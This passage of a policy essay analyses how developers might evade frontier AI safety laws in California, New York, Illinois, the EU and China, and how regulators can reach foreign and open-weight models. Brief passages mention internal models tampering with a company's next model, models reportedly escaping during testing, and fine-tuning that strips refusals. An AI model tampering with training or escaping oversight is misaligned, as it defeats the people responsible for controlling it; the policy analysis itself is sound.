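This tactic is possible but undocumented, and it would put a leading company at a disadvantage. A developer that had planned to use 3 × 10^26 operations would give up two thirds of its training and probably lose customers to rivals with better models. The disadvantage shrinks as training methods improve. If they became twice as efficient every year, the same model would need 1.5 × 10^26 operations after one year and 0.75 × 10^26 after two, which is below the threshold.

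### Distilling a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which can preserve much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose Birch trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a smaller model with 2 × 10^25. Birch is still a frontier developer because of the large model. But SB 53 counts further training of an existing model toward that model's total and doesn't mention distillation, so the small model probably doesn't count as a frontier model. Birch could then release the small model without a risk report and leave it out of its safety framework.

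If Cedar paid for access to Birch's model and trained a small copy on its answers, Cedar could stay outside SB 53 completely. Birch's terms of service might forbid this, but it would be up to Birch to enforce them.

An early New York State Senate text defined "knowledge distillation" to include training on a larger model's output, and the act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to make. The amended act no longer includes that clause.

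The EU rules work better when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats the small model as part of the large one's life cycle. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the original model's computing counts towards the total. Under the guidelines, different considerations apply when another company modifies a model, so Cedar's position is less certain.

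Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to stay under a compute threshold. It is also a normal way to make models faster and cheaper to run, so it would be hard to prove that a company used it to avoid a law.

### Spending compute after training

A developer can also get more out of a model, without increasing the computing used to train it, by using more computing when the model runs. It can let the model work on each problem for longer, or run it many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a way into a secure computer system on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

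*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) notes that this kind of computing can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute suggests. The state thresholds don't count it. Under the Code, a large increase can require a company to reassess a model, but only if the model already has systemic-risk status. For other general-purpose models, the EU would have to rely on designation.

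Developers already do this for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that does it to avoid a law has to pay for the extra computing every time someone uses the model. That would be a large expense for a chatbot with millions of users but a small one for an attacker with a single valuable target.

### Dividing the work between companies

A company can't escape the revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary, because all three states add together the revenues of companies under common control. The states don't add together those companies' computing, which leaves a gap in California.

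Suppose Birch trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and Elm, an independent company, fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. A court might still hold that the act covers them, because it requires courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes.

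The New York and Illinois laws address this directly by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", in both the New York State Senate text of the amended act and the Illinois General Assembly text. In the EU, Birch's share alone is above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Elm would probably become a provider too, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for becoming one by modifying another company's model at one third of the original computing, and Elm used half.

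A large company could also buy a finished model from a small laboratory without buying the laboratory. In New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. The buyer would therefore have no duty to publish a safety framework, unless the authorities could show that it was acting in concert with the laboratory. If the company bought the whole laboratory, the company's own revenue would count toward the threshold.

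These arrangements also remain possibilities. A leading developer would probably lose a lot by using them, because it would have to share its most valuable asset with a company it didn't control. A small laboratory that needs a partner anyway would lose much less.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Developers often use their strongest models themselves before selling them, or without ever selling them. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that staff "widely used" its Mythos model internally late in its development. Anthropic also reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with a preview version.

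The models a company uses internally can be more dangerous than the public versions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because their researchers find the unrestricted version more useful. Companies may also let an internal model change code or start training runs, so a model that behaved badly could tamper with the company's next model.

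SB 53 covers internal use, but less strictly than public releases. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if officials agree to it. The developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders.

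Kwon and Casper object that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". Illinois uses the same word without defining it. Internal models can also change gradually. Suppose Alder assesses a model in January, then trains it further on company code every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but Alder can say that no single change was big enough to require a new disclosure. Its next quarterly summary would only have to mention whatever assessments Alder had made.

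The start-up from the table could avoid even these duties. If it used its model only for its own research and funded itself with investors' money, it wouldn't count as large and would have no release to report. It would still have to report serious incidents, but would face no penalty under the act if it didn't.

It isn't clear whether the EU's rules apply to a model that never leaves the company, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, and one of the act's recitals treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in regular operation would be covered, since companies normally connect them to other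 software. They also argue that the exemption for scientific research shouldn't cover speeding up commercial AI development.

Even if they are right, the AI Office might learn little, because the Code requires a detailed model report only when a company puts a model on the market. Before that, officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety process and reports of any serious incidents.

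It is well documented that companies keep some models for internal use, but they have good business reasons to do so, and there is little evidence that they do it to avoid regulation. Keeping a model internal used to have an obvious cost, because a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly. The more the model speeds up the company's own research, the smaller that cost becomes. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers must disclose about internal models. They propose that developers disclose, for example, how long these models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

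### Defining the danger narrowly

A large developer covered by SB 53 can still reduce what the law requires of it by writing a narrow framework. It can't leave out biological weapons, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. But the developer sets the thresholds for deciding when a model could pose such a risk. Birch might say that extra safeguards are necessary only if a model can guide a complete beginner through making a virus without a single mistake. A model that guided a biology graduate through most of the work would then need no extra safeguards.

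The developer also explains in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require a new report. New York requires detail and the Code requires justification, and either requirement might expose an evasive explanation, but California can rely only on its ban on misleading statements.

This is the best documented of the six methods. For example, xAI removed some cyberattack thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, though it did so before SB 53 took effect and may have had other reasons. The method is also by far the easiest, because the company keeps its computing power, customers and control, and only has to rewrite a document and publish a justification.

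### Why legislators use thresholds anyway

A big practical advantage of compute thresholds is that a company can work out whether it is covered before it starts training. It has to plan the computing in advance, and the total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. The EU requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. A test of dangerous abilities, by contrast, has to wait until there is a model to test, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

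Thresholds also spare small firms. California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be needed. In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

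One alternative is to select models by what they can do. The EU does this in part. The Commission can consider test results and the number of users when it designates a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to a model that the compute threshold missed. But the extra duties apply to a model designated this way only once the Commission informs the provider, so a dangerous model could be on sale for months before then. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says that the Department of Technology may also recommend criteria based on capabilities.

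Another is to select companies by their total spending on AI and apply the duties to all their models. New York's original $100 million test was a step in this direction, although it counted only spending on frontier models. If the duties applied to every model such a company made or used, it would gain nothing by distilling a model or stopping training just below 10^26 operations. SB 53's whistleblower rules already work a little like this, since they protect employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

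A spending test would still miss the small laboratory with the virus-design model. To cover it, regulators would need the power to designate individual models, including specialised ones. The EU's designation power does not extend to specialised models.

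## Reach over foreign developers

A developer can be above every threshold and still escape a law because it works in another country. Suppose the riskiest of the five developers in the earlier example, with its 10% yearly risk, is a foreign company that ignores the rules. A 2% cap then leaves the total risk at 13.6%, because the other four already meet it.

Claiming authority over a company abroad is much easier than enforcing it. A legislature can give a law extraterritorial reach, meaning it applies to people or conduct outside the country. But officials can't search an office in Beijing or take money from a Chinese bank unless Chinese authorities help them. On their own, they can act only on what is within their borders, such as customers, payments, servers and local partners.

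### What brings a foreign model under the law

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Selling online access, offering a chatbot on a website, putting an app in an app store and copying the model onto a customer's computers all count. Using the model internally also counts if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

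A model can also reach the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a Chinese developer sells a model to a Korean firm, which builds it into translation software and sells the software in France. The Commission would treat the Chinese developer as the provider unless the developer had excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the Korean firm would take on the provider's duties. The developer can therefore use a sentence in a contract to shift those duties to a company that may know little about the model's training and can't secure the original weights.

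A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. Under Article 54 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative checks that the developer has met its duties, keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Developers of free open-source models don't need a representative unless their models pose systemic risks.

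The representative gives officials a contact and, sometimes, an informant. But Article 54 doesn't require the representative to pay the developer's fines, and the representative may have no control over the model. Some developers hire an outside firm as their representative, such as Prighter. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Prighter's founder, Mätzler, describes the AI Office's first formal requests.

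The American states have to establish both that the law covers the company's conduct and that a court has power over the company. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no such limit, but California courts presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it should. A model on sale to Californians would probably satisfy either test.

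A court's power over a company is called personal jurisdiction. Under US Supreme Court decisions since 1945, a state's courts can hear a case like this against a company based elsewhere only if the company chose to deal with the state and the lawsuit relates to those dealings. Selling subscriptions to thousands of Californians would probably count. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company in California over data it had taken from his phone, although the company hadn't singled out California from other states. That decision would help California against a foreign app that misused customers' data. It might help less in a case about a missing safety framework, because the company could argue that the case concerned its management in Beijing and not its dealings with Californians.

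### A Chinese developer with no office abroad

Suppose a Beijing company called Larch has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $800 million last year. Its staff, computers and bank accounts are all in China, but people in Paris and San Francisco pay to use its chatbot through a website and a phone app. Larch is a large frontier developer under the state definitions, and the AI Act presumes that its model poses systemic risks.

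| Authority | What it could demand from Larch | What it could seize, block or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and the Commission | Documents, access to the model for testing, safety measures, a fine | Could tell Larch to restrict, withdraw or recall the model; could pursue assets in the EU |
| California | A published framework, risk reports, incident reports, a fine | Could pursue assets in the US through the courts; SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for withdrawal |
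| New York | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement naming owners and contacts | Could pursue assets in the US; Larch may not operate its model in the state without the statement |
| Illinois | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Could pursue assets in the US |
| US federal government | Nothing under a general frontier-safety law, since Congress hasn't passed one | Could bar American companies from dealing with Larch on national security grounds |

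The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Officials can first request documents, then test the model themselves, then require changes, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). They can also ask for access to source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larch could be fined about $24 million. *Article 93* (European Commission) also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned that power in September 2026, but only for "extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

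These measures are addressed to the provider, so if Larch ignored them, officials would have to work through companies within their reach. EU product-safety law lets authorities ask internet companies to restrict access to an online seller that has ignored an order, and they might be able to use this power against the chatbot. A court that had fined Larch could also try to collect the fine from money an app store owed the company. Neither step would let anyone inspect the Beijing office.

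In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still open the chatbot in a web browser.

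The AI Office has had more cooperation from American developers. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Euronews, the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Both companies have large businesses in Europe to protect. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the recipients, so it isn't clear whether a Chinese developer was among them.

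The law's reach is disputed even when companies cooperate. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin say that testing falls under the act's research exemption.

The US government can also take the blunter step of stopping American companies from using a foreign product, as it did in 2024 when it banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In July, Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC* that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI. But a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the existing use is hard to track. Its foreword compares the situation to earlier problems with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned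 about their equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. Developers that release their weights for download are even harder to shut out.

### Market access and the choice to stay away

A foreign developer may obey a country's law that it could otherwise ignore, because it wants customers there. It may then follow the same rules everywhere, because running two versions of its business costs more than running one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012 because of the EU's influence on products such as chemicals and on privacy policies. She gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, with capable regulators and stricter rules than elsewhere. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it hard or expensive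 to treat that market differently from others.

The EU easily meets the first condition. Its rules apply to developers that serve European users, so a developer can't escape them by moving its headquarters. The AI Office's capacity is more doubtful. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the most advanced models small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

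A developer can limit some precautions to Europe but not others. Larch can easily write a report for Brussels alone, or add stronger refusals to the version it sells in France. But it can't protect a model's weights from theft only in France, and if a test shows that a model is dangerous, the danger isn't limited to Europeans. If the EU could get Larch to secure its weights, people everywhere would be safer.

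These worldwide precautions also give Larch more reason to leave the EU. If it earns $60 million a year in profit there and the EU's rules would cost it $40 million, it stays. If the precautions also delayed its launches elsewhere, at a cost of another $50 million, obeying would cost $90 million and Larch would do better to withdraw. It could also launch elsewhere first and come to Europe once it had finished the paperwork.

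Several companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months after its American and British launches, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring after an order from the Italian data protection authority, which later acted against DeepSeek. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU, citing competition rules, and brought it to European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said that it wouldn't release its coming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then denied people and companies based there the right to use such models.

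All these disputes were mainly about privacy, competition or general uncertainty. They show that withdrawal is a realistic threat, but not that developers would leave over duties to prevent catastrophes. Most of the delays were also temporary.

Withdrawal is a much worse outcome for catastrophic risk than for privacy. If an app that misuses personal data leaves Europe, Europeans' data is safer. But if Larch leaves Europe and keeps selling the same model in Brazil, a customer there can still use it to make a virus that could reach Paris. Larch's yearly risk is nearly unchanged, and the AI Office has lost most of its influence over the company.

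### The rules that bind Chinese developers at home

Chinese authorities, unlike the AI Office, can question Larch's managers, inspect its computers and close its business. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported investigation of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot by China's internet regulator. But the investigation concerns data that may have reached Anthropic rather than the danger of the companies' models.

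Since August 2023, China has had binding rules on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. In practice the regulator can stop a launch, which is more power than any of the three American states gave itself. But the rules are mostly about what a chatbot says. A supporting technical standard lists 31 risks, and nearly all concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct or individual rights. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so Larch could train a dangerous model for its own use or for foreign customers without the assessment.

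China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards body updated in September 2025, comes closer to American and European concerns. It discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make biological and other weapons, but it is voluntary.

Comprehensive legislation could close this gap. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that Jiang Yi, a spokesman for China's economic planning agency, promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on an AI law. 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that he also called for stronger risk monitoring and said that humans must direct AI's development. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), another official at the agency, Wang Ruomeng, said on 3 November that China would accelerate a basic, comprehensive AI law, pass further rules on data, computing power and algorithms, and set safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI's whole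 life cycle.

Standards for the "whole life cycle" would reach further than the 2023 rules if they covered training and internal use. But Caixin's account of the announcement contains no thresholds, penalties or deadlines, and China still has no national law specifically on AI. At the same press conference, officials promised to spread AI through more industries, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Until a draft appears, it would be a mistake to count the plan as a minimum standard for catastrophic risk. But the Chinese government has the means to impose such a standard quickly if it decides to, so it would also be wrong to describe Chinese developers as unregulated.

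### Chips, cloud computing and certification

Other countries could also influence Larch through what it buys. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies design and make the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers could get round this by renting chips in data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, a US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

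These controls limit how capable Larch's models can become, and a weaker model is usually less dangerous. But they don't require any precautions, since Larch loses access to the chips whether it tests its models for two months or two days. The controls might even make Larch less careful, if falling behind tempts real companies to cut corners as it tempted people in the simplified race experiment. An export rule would work more like a minimum standard if Larch could get a licence by accepting outside tests and securing its weights.

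Cloud companies could enforce conditions of this kind. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that they verify foreign customers' identities and report those training powerful models. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) go further and suggest licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed AI company and would have to report customers training frontier models. Larch could avoid such a rule by using data centres in China, so the rule would work best alongside limits on chip exports.

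Governments could also recognise each other's checks. If the AI Office accepted an Illinois audit, for instance, a developer could avoid repeating some of the work, which would make compliance cheaper. But each government has to trust the other's standards, and a country that doesn't check for catastrophic risks has little for others to recognise. Christoph notes that a network including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea is developing shared methods for evaluating advanced AI, which provides some of the groundwork for mutual recognition.

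Trager and colleagues propose using recognition to put pressure on governments. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt and enforce agreed minimum standards for its developers. Members would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. If China were uncertified, a car company in Shanghai that used Larch's model might lose its European customers, which would give it a reason to press Beijing for better rules.

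The most original part is that countries could be required to impose the bans in order to be certified. International agreements often fail because each member hopes another will take the trouble to punish a violator. Under this plan, a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. The proposal borrows from existing bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. Each country's own regulator would inspect its companies, which should ease fears that foreign inspectors would steal secrets. Trager and colleagues suggest that a few major countries could start the organisation and use trade to draw in others.

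The plan has serious weaknesses, several of which Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Software is harder to stop at a border than aircraft or ships, and the great powers have less of a common interest in AI than they had in limiting nuclear weapons. If one very large market left, others might follow. An organisation without China would put pressure on Larch, but one without the United States would lack the main source of leverage over chips. The plan also excludes military AI, so a government could move its riskiest project into the army and keep its certificate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exceptions for military and national security systems, like the AI Act's, recur in the laws of the countries it covers.

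### Whether a domestic floor hands over the lead

Opponents of domestic rules argue that a minimum standard slows careful companies but not their foreign rivals. If Alder has to spend two more months on testing and Larch doesn't, Larch may get the more powerful model first, and the leading developer may then be a less careful one. This worry is reasonable, and the size of the effect matters a great deal.

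The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to test this. In the earlier two-team case, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 without a floor. Suppose a domestic floor holds only one of them to at least 0.8.

| | No floor | Domestic floor, rival responds | Domestic floor, rival stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rival's safety level | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the foreign rival finishes first | 50% | 61% | 76% |
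| Chance that the domestic team wins safely | 25% | 31% | 20% |
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 27% | 43% |

The opponents are right that the rival gets ahead more often. But if the rival uses its advantage to be more careful, the domestic team wins less often but wins safely more often, so a government that cared only about its own side winning safely would still choose the floor. If the rival doesn't become more careful, such a government would reject the floor, although the chance of disaster would still fall. The argument therefore depends partly on how foreign companies behave when they are ahead. Players in the race experiment took more risks when they were behind, which weakly suggests that a company would be more careful when ahead, but the players were not running AI companies.

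Actual floors are also much less demanding than a jump from 0.5 to 0.8. The state laws mostly require companies to publish documents and follow their own frameworks, which is unlikely to delay a developer by many months. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes American companies' use of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best. A floor that made American models much more expensive could increase that use, but the present ones probably don't. A foreign developer that sells in Europe has the same legal duties as its rivals there, so weak enforcement against foreign companies would create more of an unfair advantage than the rules themselves.

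Some precautions could even protect the lead. The committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports a joint statement alleging that Chinese firms had used distillation "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024. A duty to detect and block the mass questioning used for distillation would make it harder for rivals to catch up. SB 53's security requirement doesn't clearly include such a duty, because it concerns the theft of unreleased weights, and a company can distil a model without having its weights.

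## Reach over open-weight models

Officials have some leverage over a foreign company like Larch because it has to keep running its chatbot to earn money from it. If Larch published the model's weights instead, anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy, and the copies would keep working whatever happened to Larch. This would also be true if the publisher were in California or France. A floor can change how a company tests and protects an open-weight model before publication, but it has very little effect on the model afterwards.

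### What a publisher gives up

A company that runs its own model can monitor customers, tighten safeguards, block people who misuse the model and, as a last resort, switch it off. A developer permanently loses all these options when it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

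Developers build some protections into the model itself, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and AISI says refusals are often easy to undo this way. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, doing so takes little expertise or money, and the hosting platform Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. A publisher can try more durable protections, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but AISI knows of no approach that guarantees safety.

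### One model, from publisher to user

Suppose Birch has become a large frontier developer that does business in both California and the EU. It trains a general-purpose model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations and uploads the weights to Depot, a hosting platform. Elm, a small software firm in Lyon, downloads Heron and trains it on court documents to make a legal assistant. This training takes another 10^23 operations and unintentionally weakens Heron's refusals. Elm uploads its version to Depot, and a stranger downloads it and runs it at home.

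| Party | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Birch, the publisher | All the duties for models with systemic risk | Follow its framework, publish a risk report, report incidents |
| Depot, the host | None as a model provider | None |
| Elm, the modifier | Usually none as a model provider; possibly some for the legal assistant | None |
| The stranger | None as a model provider | None |

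SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, because the definition of "deploy" in AGORA's copy includes making a model available for copying or modification. Birch must therefore publish its risk report by the day it uploads Heron. After that, its duties have much less effect. SB 53 requires a framework to cover security only for unreleased weights, and the security commitment in the EU's Code also ends once anyone can download the weights.

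Birch must still report serious incidents to California, but it can't see what the stranger is doing, so it may first hear of an incident from the news. Members of the public can also report these incidents to the state. In the EU, Birch must keep assessing Heron's risks, but if it finds a new danger, it can correct only its own copy and hope that others download the correction.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's platform is the provider, so Depot does not have the provider's duties.

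### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the same guidelines, Elm becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes Heron's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A third of Heron's total is 10^26 operations, a thousand times what Elm used. If Elm didn't know Heron's total and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 operations, still more than 30 times what Elm used.

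If Elm did pass the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties for its version, although its documentation would have to cover only the changes. The Commission reasons that Birch can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risk. It accepts that few modifications are this large today but expects more in future.

The test spares thousands of small firms from duties they couldn't meet. But it's a poor way to detect lost safeguards, because removing them takes little computing. Someone could remove all of Heron's refusals, making it far more dangerous, and stay well below the threshold. The guidelines leave some room to act, since the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying question includes systemic risk. The European Commission's FAQ is less flexible. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional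 circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third figure. Neither document is binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

Even a favourable ruling would help little against someone who uploads altered models under a false name. It is best to deal with this risk before Birch publishes Heron, by testing what the model can do without its refusals, but SB 53 doesn't require that test.

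### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or guidance for companies that build on the model, but the copyright and training-data duties still apply. The guidelines justify the exemption by saying that open models help research and that much about them is already public.

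A publisher gets the exemption only if the model is free of charge and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. A licence for research only doesn't qualify, and neither does one that makes companies with many users ask for permission. The publisher may forbid particular uses that threaten public safety, although this is unlikely to stop criminals.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Birch cannot use it for Heron. For the most dangerous models, a bigger problem is that an open model may not count as having systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. That is below the 10^25 above which the EU presumes systemic risk, and far below the states' threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, close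 to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Epoch estimates, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing to train.

Unless the Commission designates such a model, the act does not require its publisher to assess catastrophic risks. Some newer open models may be above the threshold, but Epoch's data includes no training estimate for Kimi K2.6 or Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

### Withdrawing a model after download

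The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the AI Act was written for products that a company can take back. *Article 3* defines both terms for AI systems (finished products such as Elm's legal assistant) but not for the models inside them. Withdrawal means trying to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means trying to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled.

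If the same meanings apply to models, Birch could withdraw Heron by deleting it from Depot. It could not really recall Heron, because it can't disable the copy on the stranger's computer and could only ask people to delete their copies. The European Commission can address requests to withdraw or recall a model only to providers, so a request sent to Birch might not affect Elm's altered version.

Whether this matters depends on the danger. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded Heron and 99.9% of them obey the request, which leaves 100 copies. If the danger is a fault that could make Heron damage the systems of ordinary businesses, the request removes most of the risk. If the danger is that Heron can help someone make a virus, the people who keep their copies are likely to include the ones officials are worried about, and any of them can upload it again.

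### Hosts and cloud services

Hosting platforms can act faster than a regulator. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, though people had already downloaded it. A law could require platforms to remove dangerous models and their altered versions. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to deal with reports of illegal content, but it is unclear whether a model counts as illegal content just because its publisher skipped a risk assessment.

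Removal would mostly stop casual users, since determined ones could turn to file-sharing networks or a host abroad. A platform would be more useful before the first download. For example, Depot could refuse to publish a model as powerful as Heron until Birch had posted its risk report, or could verify who downloads the model. The Commission's guidelines allow reasonable user checks without loss of the open-source exemption. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

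Cloud companies are another possible chokepoint, because many people who download a large model have to rent computers to run it. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down the resources used to train an advanced model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A similar rule for running models would be harder to enforce, because the cloud company would need to know which model each customer was using, and one of the main attractions of open models is that a hospital or bank can use them privately.

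This leverage is also temporary. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open models need specialised hardware but others fit on a personal device. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. Cloud checks might therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability by about a year, which would be worth having if defenders used the time.

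### How far open models trail

Open models would matter less for catastrophic risk if they were many years behind the best closed ones. Several groups have estimated the lag by asking how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open model does now. Epoch combines many tests into one index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. AISI measured hacking ability with 70 short tasks and simulated company networks.

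| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

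The lag may be longer on private tests because developers tune their open models to public test questions, in which case the shorter figures slightly understate the lag. It's hard to find a trend in estimates made with such different methods. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

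Still, all of these estimates are under a year. If Alder's safeguards stop criminals from using its model to break into computers, they may be able to get a comparable ability without safeguards several months later. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Defenders may have to work quickly, though. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the next version, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

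An open publisher can therefore be the least careful developer even when its model isn't the most capable in the world.

### The case for a higher standard

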